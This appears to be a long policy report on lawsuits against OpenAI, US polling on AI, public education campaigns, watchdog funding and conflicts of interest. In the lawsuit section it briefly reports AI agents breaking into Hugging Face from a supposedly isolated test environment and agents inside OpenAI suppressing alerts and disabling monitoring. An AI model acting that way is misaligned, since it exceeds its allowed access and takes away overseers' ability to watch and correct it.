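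OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit". It could argue that the break-in is over, that it has since strengthened its controls, and that Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff. If LASST relied on California's computer crime law, OpenAI could also argue that the law punishes people who knowingly enter a system without permission, and that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. But LASST's request is fairly modest, since a judge could order a company to keep its software out of other people's computers without needing a theory of AI risk.

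The November suit asks for far more. According to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, the four nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own admissions. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in 2025 that there was a 25% chance AI development would end in disaster. The nonprofits also argue that the danger is growing as companies use AI systems to build their successors.

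Such statements help show that the companies knew the risk. They are less useful for showing deception, since a company that has publicly warned of disaster can argue that it hid nothing. The nonprofits would also have to persuade a judge to act against a catastrophe that hasn't happened, using evidence that consists partly of forecasts.

The companies' strongest defence is probably that a judge shouldn't decide whether frontier AI development continues. California courts can decline unfair competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy. The companies can add that legislators considered catastrophic risk when they passed SB 53 and chose disclosure over a ban. The nonprofits can reply that SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, and that in its opening findings the legislature expects developers to take due care in proportion to the risk. That reply might persuade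 a judge to require particular precautions, but it is unlikely to justify a freeze on all new models.

### California's case against OpenAI

In August, a group of state attorneys general complained in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. Rob Bonta's investigation in California was public by 6 September, when Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) summarised Politico's report on it.

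Bonta sued on 16 November. He argues that OpenAI created a public nuisance and engaged in unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times. Neither that report nor the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53.

He alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also calls the company's safety and security promises deceptive. If a court agrees, a company could face legal consequences for breaking a safety promise, even one outside its SB 53 framework. The policies and dated statements that watchdogs save are useful evidence in such cases.

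Bonta's suit overlaps considerably with the nonprofits' claims. All three suits accuse OpenAI of developing AI unsafely, and Bonta and LASST both focus on Hugging Face. Like the four nonprofits, Bonta uses the company's own publications against it, citing its October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That disclosure could also help LASST answer the argument that the problem is over.

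Bonta's investigation began before the nonprofits filed either of their suits, and none of this shows that they prompted the state to sue. His case is also easier to bring because, as attorney general, he doesn't have to show that his office lost money or suffered a special injury. He can seek OpenAI's profits, while private plaintiffs in unfair competition cases can recover only money in which they have an ownership interest (*Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin*, California Supreme Court, 2003). He wants OpenAI to change how it operates, which a judge is much more likely to order than an end to new models.

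OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack, and to its stronger safeguards. Bonta's office says OpenAI still hasn't answered detailed questions about other incidents.

Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the two November suits had barely begun by early December. The first important rulings will probably be on whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a valid legal claim. A judge is also likely to consider at that stage whether the nonprofits have standing.

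## Public education and what it changes

Legislators write the laws that judges enforce against companies, and they respond partly to voters. Many AI groups therefore spend money on what they call public education. The term covers four aims, and a project that succeeds at one can easily fail at another.

| Aim | Example | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Teach people how AI works | A free online course | They can answer questions they got wrong before, and still can months later |
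| Inform them about company conduct | A report card or a tracker of political spending | They know what a company promised and did, and some act on it as customers, staff or voters |
| Persuade them of a policy | An advert for compulsory safety tests | They support the policy more than similar people who didn't see the advert, and some contact a legislator |
| Let them deliberate | A citizens' assembly | They reach informed views after hearing several sides, and officials respond to their proposals |

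A course on how chatbots work might leave people less worried. That is fine if the aim was to teach them, but not if the funder wanted support for a ban. Similarly, a citizens' assembly can succeed even if its members end up disagreeing with the organisers.

### The main forms and their reach

Finland's Elements of AI is probably the best known free course on AI. The University of Helsinki and Reaktor, a technology company, launched it in 2018 to teach the basics to 1% of Finns, or about 55,000 people. Its organisers have since counted more than a million sign-ups worldwide, though many people who sign up for free online courses never finish them. The course explains machine learning and some of its effects on society, and doesn't campaign for any law.

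*The AI Doc*, a documentary about the dangers and promise of advanced AI, opened in American cinemas in March 2026. It took $1.27 million, about half of it in the first weekend, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026). At $12 a ticket, that is about 106,000 people, or roughly one American adult in 2,500. Streaming began on 14 April, according to Rotten Tomatoes' *The AI Doc* (2026), and may have brought the film a much larger audience. Free online video often reaches more people than cinema. A 2025 video from the channel AI in Context, about a scenario in which companies lose control of their AI, has had several million views by YouTube's count, though some will be repeats and others will have lasted only a minute or so.

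ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, briefs legislators in person. Leticia García Martínez, a staff member, reported briefing more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. By December 2025, more than 100 had publicly backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. This is better evidence than a view count because each of them took a public position, but it doesn't show how many already agreed with ControlAI or how many would vote for a law that their party opposed.

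Both sides of the debate also buy advertising. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the Leading the Future network, announced a $10 million campaign in late 2025 to promote AI and a single national law. Advertisers usually count impressions, the number of times an advert appears. Ten million impressions could mean ten million people saw an advert once or half a million saw it 20 times.

None of these figures shows whether anyone learned anything or changed their mind. People also choose most of what they watch, so a film about AI risk will tend to attract people who already worry about it.

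### What Americans think of AI

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

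The exact percentages depend heavily on the questions. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a figure of 63% from a February survey, almost the same as AP-NORC's. But Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among people who gave an opinion, 75% said "too quickly", about ten points more than in the AP-NORC poll. Comparing different pollsters' figures is therefore a poor way to tell whether opinion has changed.

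Support also falls when a question mentions what people might have to give up. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, which few people would refuse if it had no drawbacks. In a Politico poll in September 2026, people chose between pausing work on more powerful AI and continuing for its benefits. Between 45% and 51% of people in six countries chose to pause, and 31% to 40% chose to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

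### Where the concern came from

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the most useful trend because Pew has asked the same question since 2021. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was still 52% in June 2026.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the well-known open letters about AI risk followed in spring 2023, so yearly polls can't easily separate their effects. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) found that acceptance of AI also fell in Switzerland between surveys in early 2022 and mid-2023. The years since 2023 are more informative. Campaign groups grew and spent far more, yet Pew's figure barely moved. The campaigns may have had little effect on this measure, or they may have offset the reassurance people got from using helpful AI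 tools.

Other polling does show a recent rise in concern. In a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, Semafor reports. But Gallup (2026) notes that attitudes had improved over the previous two years, when campaigners were already issuing warnings.

Jobs are a more likely cause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of it, while age and party made little difference. The link could partly run the other way, since people who already dislike AI may expect it to destroy jobs. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans feared permanent job losses and 61% were worried about how much power AI uses. People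 who think a new data centre has raised their electricity bill are reminded of it every month, even without a campaign.

Incidents also seem to attract more attention than warnings do. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) examined online searches and found that those for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the open letters and the 2023 UK summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Civil society had some part in that coverage, because the nonprofit Tech Justice Law Project helped the parents of one teenager, Adam Raine, sue OpenAI.

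The Hugging Face hack's effect on public concern is less clear. In May, two months before the hack, YouGov (2026) had already found that 71% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast. The hack may have made existing worries more specific without making many more people worried.

### Whether concern has become knowledge or votes

Polls rarely test what people know about AI. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) asked respondents how much they had read or heard about concerns over AI programs, and 35% said a little or nothing, including half of independents. But people can hear about these concerns without knowing which companies have published a safety framework or what SB 53 requires.

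Concern about AI has also turned into political priorities much less than one might expect. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI among their two most important issues. The 25% in the title are voters who thought extinction likely but didn't put AI in their top two. Only about 2% of voters thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, so this group was hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority.

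Voters who worry about AI may also not know what to do about it. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten wanted careful development, but they split almost evenly over whether the industry (28%), the states (26%) or Congress (24%) should oversee it. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI. Data centres featured prominently in some 2026 races, but voters who oppose a local data centre don't necessarily support safety tests.

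### Experiments with messages about AI risk

The best way to test whether a message works is to show it to a randomly chosen group and compare them with people who didn't see it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines with opening passages about AI catastrophes. Others saw five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none.

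The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but that rise could easily have been chance once the researchers accounted for the number of effects they tested.

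Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, as many critics fear. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophes rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result was borderline, and the drop did not appear in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group still thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes.

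Hoes and Gilardi didn't report questioning people again later, so their experiments don't show how long the effects last. On other subjects, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) found in *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* that roughly half of the initial effect of reading an opinion article remained after ten days. If the effect of catastrophe headlines faded at the same rate, the rise of 0.28 would be about 0.14 after ten days.

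Trippenbach and colleagues studied which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages on six themes and showed them to 1,063 Americans four at a time, asking which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. The researchers think people push away reminders of death and struggle to care about dangers they have never experienced.

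This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six are persuasive. It also doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind or would sign anything. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can pull down a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, so the theme people find most compelling may not be the one that gets them to act.

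The ranking also dates from October 2025, before campaigners could cite the Hugging Face hack. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals used dials to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the most effective story began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the hack, and only then raised catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to be conclusive, but a real incident would plausibly make a catastrophe easier to imagine.

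Some advocates report much larger effects from much weaker tests. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, gave 100 people one of four short readings about AI risk, and 79% said it had made them more concerned. All four readings were alarming, so the study had no comparison group. The survey had three answers for "more concerned" and one for "less", and 20 of the 100 people were Wilson's friends and family. The study shows that people will say a reading affected them, but it did not measure their views before and after.

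*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. But these people had chosen to attend, and most of the public would probably have started much lower than 50%. The survey also had no control group.

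### Letting people deliberate

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative group of people, give them balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Stanford University used this method with young American voters in 2024. Support for a federal role in preventing the sale or use of biased algorithms rose from 48.6% to 54.5%, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute.

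That turned a minority into a majority, but the change was small compared with others at the same event. Opposition to repealing the Affordable Care Act, the main US health insurance law, rose by 20 points. Support for free public university tuition for students who couldn't otherwise afford it fell from 66% to 56%, so the discussions didn't increase support for government action on every issue.

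People can also change their minds between two surveys for reasons unrelated to the discussion, such as the news. A control group that answers both surveys but doesn't deliberate helps to separate those changes from the effects of the discussion. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) used a control group of 1,108 people when it ran a forum for Meta on chatbots, with 1,545 participants in four countries. It reported substantial changes of opinion, and the views of chatbot users and non-users generally moved closer together.

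AI companies have paid for much of this work. Malkin and Alnemr describe deliberative projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In a later forum, in which Meta and Microsoft took part, 503 people in the United States and India considered how AI agents should behave. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were cautious about medical and financial uses, but open to them if the agents had safeguards such as asking for approval. These findings are useful to companies designing agents, but a forum on how agents should behave can't show whether the public wants companies to build more powerful ones.

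Stanford's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* was closer to what a legislature needs, because it covered the proposals in a Colorado law on AI. In October 2025 it brought together 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with separate control groups for each.

A citizens' assembly asks its members to write proposals as well as answer questions. In Switzerland, 40 people met over two weekends in November 2025 and produced 20 proposals on AI. Nenad Stojanović, who co-founded the association that ran the assembly, says in *AI, good servant, bad master*, from the Swiss university EPFL, that the process turns intuitive opinion into considered judgement. Testing that claim would require asking members the same questions before and after the assembly. A separate EPFL survey found that 10% of respondents trusted technology companies to develop AI responsibly, while 57% trusted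 universities. That may be one reason for a university rather than a company to host an assembly.

### What the "truth" campaign could measure

The American anti-smoking campaign "truth" is supported by much better evidence than any AI campaign. It began in 2000 and taught teenagers about the health risks of smoking and how tobacco companies had marketed cigarettes and hidden their dangers. Farrelly and colleagues (2005) evaluated it in *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence*.

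The researchers used yearly surveys of about 50,000 school pupils from 1997 to 2002, including several years before the campaign. The adverts ran nationally, but pupils saw many more of them in some television markets than in others. If the adverts worked, smoking should have fallen faster where pupils saw more of them, and it did. The researchers adjusted for other influences, such as cigarette prices, then estimated how many pupils would have smoked without the campaign.

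Smoking among the pupils fell 7.3 percentage points, from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. Farrelly and colleagues attributed about 22% of that drop, or 1.6 points, to the campaign. Because the adverts were not randomly assigned to places, some unmeasured difference between those places could have affected the result. The method is still far stronger than asking viewers whether an advert impressed them.

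AI campaigns have no outcome comparable to a teenager deciding not to smoke, which directly reduces the harm an anti-smoking campaign targets and can be counted in a survey. Someone who watches a film about AI risk can't stop OpenAI from training a model, and cancelling a chatbot subscription would do very little to prevent a catastrophe. Campaigners care most about passing laws, which have many causes, and preventing disasters that may never happen.

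Even a good outcome measure would need large samples. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it couldn't reliably detect an effect of 1.6 points. A group with enough money could run its adverts in randomly chosen districts and, over the next six months, compare them with the rest on what people know about AI and how many contact their legislators. This would show whether the campaign had changed anything beyond the number of views, but not whether it had made AI safer.

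### The charge of alarmism

Critics say advocates who call their work education are often just frightening people. A *Nature* editorial in 2023 argued that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and that attention should go to present harms. *Big bang, low bar* replies with a basic principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Even a 1% chance of human extinction would be far too high to leave out of public discussion.

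That reply justifies discussing extinction but not exaggerating the odds. A campaigner who tells people that disaster is certain, without mentioning that many experts disagree, is still misleading them. The editorial's argument about distraction is weaker, given Hoes and Gilardi's findings, although their experiments covered public opinion and not how officials or journalists spend their time.

Advocates also point out that AI companies spend far more promoting their own view of the technology. This is a good reason for critics to speak up, but it doesn't make one-sided material educational. A US tax regulation lets an educational charity argue for a position if it presents the facts fully and fairly enough for people to form their own opinion. A federal appeals court ruled in 1980 that this definition was too vague, but it is still a sensible standard for a course or a film. Organisers can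 come closer to meeting it by having people who disagree with them check the material first, much as Stanford had academics and civil society groups check its briefings for balance.

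## Who funds the watchdogs, and how companies respond to them

Very few customers would pay for report cards, lawsuits or courses about AI companies, so most of the money comes from foundations and from individuals who made fortunes in technology. Some of these individuals own shares in the companies under scrutiny. AI companies also fund nonprofits, and OpenAI has subpoenaed several nonprofits that have criticised it.

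### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest funder of work on AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that it granted $36 million to Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Other wealthy donors give directly. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens worth about $665 million on paper.

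Small donations matter more to older consumer and privacy groups. Public Citizen takes no money from companies or governments, and EPIC (2026), a privacy group that also campaigns on chatbots, asks individual supporters for donations on its website. Someone who gives $50 has almost no influence over what a group publishes, but a thousand such donations total $50,000, which wouldn't pay for one experienced researcher in San Francisco.

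Companies are the newest source of funding. Anthropic reportedly gave half of the money that Public First, the election network that favours regulation, had raised by September 2026. OpenAI funds nonprofits mainly through the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company.

### Budgets on both sides

The groups that read company policies and file complaints can be very small. The Midas Project had one employee in October 2025 (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*), though it has hired since. Encode, which helped pass SB 53, had three full-time staff (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*).

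| Organisation | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | Under $75,000 | All income in 2024 |
| Alliance for a Better Future | At least $10 million | Planned spending in 2026 |
| Common Sense Media | $25.4 million | All revenue in 2018 |
| Redwood Research | $36 million | One grant from Coefficient Giving |
| OpenAI | About $3 million | Lobbying in 2025 |
| OpenAI | At least $10 million | Pledge to one California ballot campaign in 2026 |

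The lobbying figure, from Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, is at least 40 times the Midas Project's income for the year before. But Redwood's grant is larger than OpenAI's two sums combined, so money for AI safety is not scarce everywhere. Redwood mostly does technical research, which large funders seem more willing to support than checking system cards against companies' promises.

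New money is also coming from the right. The Alliance for a Better Future, whose policy council includes the Heritage Foundation, wants laws to protect children from AI. Gorge News Center's *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (2026) reports that the alliance planned to spend at least eight figures in its first year, partly on adverts about technology executives' decisions that harm children.

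### Dependence on one funder

A group that gets most of its money from one foundation has to worry about what that foundation will think of its next report. Even a foundation that never interferes can change its priorities. Suppose a watchdog spends $1 million a year and gets $800,000 of it from one foundation. If the foundation decides to fund malaria research instead, the watchdog will have to lay off most of its staff, however good their work was.

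Finding more donors helps a watchdog less if they all hold the same kind of wealth. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares as planned. If 0.1% of that went to monitoring AI companies, watchdogs would have another $40 million a year. But Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on what AI companies are worth. A watchdog with five such donors could lose all five in one market crash. It would also know that a seriously damaging report might make its donors poorer.

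Groups can fairly reply that a foundation's money is better than a company's, and that much of this work wouldn't happen without it. OpenAI let Redwood, which Coefficient Giving funds, investigate its agents, so it evidently didn't think the funding disqualified the group.

One safeguard is a cap on the share of a group's budget that may come from any one donor. Under a 25% cap, a group would need $150,000 from other donors before it could accept $50,000 from one. That is at least twice what the Midas Project raised in total in 2024, so a cap suits established groups better than new ones. A new group could instead ask for a multi-year grant, or build a reserve large enough to keep it running if it lost its main donor.

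### Grants from the OpenAI Foundation

For years OpenAI's charity was too small a funder to have much influence. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its business, according to tax filings reported by WTOP News. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million, about a quarter of it for AI safety: $1 million to a safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling very capable AI.

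The restructuring made the OpenAI Foundation one of the richest charities in the world. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion, with no deadline, for health and for "AI resilience", which includes making models safer and preparing for biological threats. It has also funded community groups in two rounds. The first gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each. The second, announced in *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026), gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits, or about $307,000 each.

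Critics doubt that the OpenAI Foundation is independent enough of OpenAI to fund people who might criticise the company. Catherine Bracy, chief executive of the nonprofit TechEquity, called it "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Its appointments support her case. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads its work on AI resilience, and Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president, leads its work with civil society, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). A group that publishes a damaging report on OpenAI may later have to ask Zaremba or Makanju for money. The foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, also runs Sierra, which does business with OpenAI, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

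The best evidence for the defence comes from PICO California, a network of religious and community groups. It received $450,000 in the first round despite belonging to EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that wanted OpenAI's charitable assets under independent control. Its director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant placed no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and that PICO would stay active in the coalition. But one recipient's experience can't show how the others behaved. A better test would compare, over several years, how often members with and without OpenAI grants sign the coalition's letters.

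The foundation uses some safeguards. It publishes the names of its community grantees, lets them spend the money as they choose, and doesn't require them to use OpenAI's products. But its second round of grants included local newsrooms, which also monitor companies. A newsroom that takes the money should disclose it whenever it reports on OpenAI.

In late 2025 OpenAI announced $2 million in research grants for studies of AI's harms. Some critics called this "grantwashing" because small grants can give researchers a conflict of interest without addressing the largest risks. In November 2026 OpenAI pledged another $2 million to an international network that studies AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports that the researchers will control their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. These terms protect against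 OpenAI burying a bad result, but they help less if the company's money determines which questions researchers study.

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, games and apps for parents, has a more direct conflict of interest. Its Youth AI Safety Institute evaluates AI products for children and takes money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Common Sense Media says that the institute has complete editorial independence, and that the nonprofit's own past assessments of ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude found risks in both. Parents could judge the institute's independence more easily if each rating stated how much the product's maker had given.

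### Money from a company's staff and investors

A donor who owns shares in one AI company gains when a watchdog embarrasses that company's rivals. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose AI Safety Index ranks Anthropic first. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested in the same round. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so after a share listing, many more watchdogs could have donors with a stake in the company.

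None of this shows that anyone changed a grade. Outside reviewers assign the grades, and SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first. A conflict of interest is more likely to affect what a group chooses to investigate. If a watchdog never examines its donor's company, readers have no findings to check for bias.

Disclosure is the most common safeguard. In 2025, two nonprofits, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published The OpenAI Files, a long report on OpenAI. They declared that they had received no support of any kind from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI, according to The Verge's *The openai files will help you understand how sam altmans company works* (2025). This declaration is unusually specific, but it might not cover a gift from an Anthropic employee or investor. A fuller declaration would also disclose large donors' shareholdings.

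Recusal means that someone with a stake in a company takes no part in decisions about it. It works fairly well for trustees and researchers, who can stay out of the decision, but it does little about a major donor, whose wishes the people deciding may already know. Donors can also put their shares into a charity, which removes their personal profit, but the charity will still have more to give away if the company does well.

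### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition

Companies can also influence civil society by funding campaigns. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots met safety requirements. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on lobbying. OpenAI had earlier worked with Common Sense Media on AI guides for families and teachers, but its lobbyists opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

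Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure that would have let voters pass similar rules, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned some AI systems for children. Under the terms of both measures, if both passed, only the one with more votes would become law. A majority could therefore have approved the stricter measure and still seen OpenAI's take effect instead.

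On 9 January 2026 the two organisations announced a single ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required companies to work out which users were children, stop targeting adverts at them and pay for independent safety audits. OpenAI pledged at least $10 million to the campaign, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot*. The measure needed about 875,000 signatures to get on the ballot, so the pledge came to more than $11 per signature.

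Common Sense Media (2026) said that it had written the measure, that OpenAI fully supported it, and that competing measures would have confused voters. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that this kind of trust mattered for OpenAI's "societal license" to operate.

Other child-safety and consumer groups thought Common Sense Media had conceded too much. The merged measure dropped families' right to sue, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). In a February letter published by Common Cause (2026), several groups warned legislators that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing California consumer protections. Critics also objected that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI alone, as LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot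 measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports. After Common Sense Media met its critics that month, the backers put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature. In March, EPIC and others urged OpenAI to withdraw it, arguing that a company facing lawsuits over teenagers' suicides shouldn't write the rules.

The row over disclosure concerned the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, the campaign's committee. Three OpenAI lawyers set it up on 8 January, the day before the two organisations announced their agreement, according to Mysterium VPN's summary of the San Francisco Standard's reporting. In February, emails asking child-safety groups for support described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". In March, the coalition asked groups to endorse a list of policies, such as age checks and limits on advertising to children. The coalition's homepage and member list didn't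 mention OpenAI, its only funder.

Some of the groups said they learned about OpenAI's role only after the coalition had announced itself, and at least two withdrew. One nonprofit leader told the Standard that the discovery gave them "a very grimy feeling", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, found out beforehand and declined to join because, Wilkins reports, he didn't want OpenAI to write its own rules for how it deals with children.

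OpenAI had disclosed the connection to the state. Its *Statement of Members* (2026), filed with California's election authorities in January, gives the committee a name that includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". The company and Common Sense Media had also announced their partnership publicly. But a small charity that gets an email about protecting children has little reason to look up the sender in campaign-finance records. "Front group" therefore fairly describes how the coalition presented itself to the people it approached, even though a determined researcher could have found out who was behind it.

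Coalition members and an OpenAI executive told the Standard that they were fighting for the country's strongest law on AI and child safety, according to *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*. That may have been true, but it doesn't explain why the emails didn't name OpenAI, which would have taken a single line. If naming it would have put many groups off, those groups clearly cared who was paying.

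The campaign ended in a law, SB 1119, which Common Sense Media backed as a new bill in the legislature in late March and Newsom signed on 10 September. Companies must now assess the risks to children before releasing a companion chatbot, and must limit children to two hours a day unless a parent changes the setting, according to The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). OpenAI (2026) strongly supported the bill in a letter to Newsom, less than a year after its lobbyists had opposed a similar one. Common Sense Media can reasonably claim that working with OpenAI helped change the company's position. The lawsuits by bereaved parents, one of whom spoke at the signing, probably mattered at least as much.

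### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

While defending itself against Musk's lawsuit in 2025, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. They included Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The last of these sued OpenAI a year later.

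OpenAI used the subpoenas to request information about much more than Musk. It demanded that Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, provide the name of every funder, the date and size of every gift, and all documents about OpenAI's governance. Handing these over would have exposed former OpenAI employees who had spoken to him in confidence. OpenAI asked Encode for its communications about SB 53, which legislators were still debating. It reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for documents on two other California bills, one of which might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

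OpenAI said it sent the subpoenas because Musk or another competitor might be secretly funding its critics. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, called subpoenas a normal part of any lawsuit. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and hadn't fully disclosed its funding. A question about Musk was reasonable, especially for the Future of Life Institute, which had accepted $10 million from him in 2015, but OpenAI could have limited its subpoenas to that question. Johnston wrote on X that he would happily have answered it with "man I wish", as Goldman reports. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

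It is also hard to see how Encode's lobbying for SB 53 was relevant to Musk's case. The foundation's Judith Bell called the subpoena it received a fishing expedition to learn the critics' strategy, and Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, called the demands intimidation. Outsiders cannot know OpenAI's motives, but the demands would have given it useful political information.

OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. She also signed the January 2026 filing for the child-safety committee, whose website did not mention OpenAI's role.

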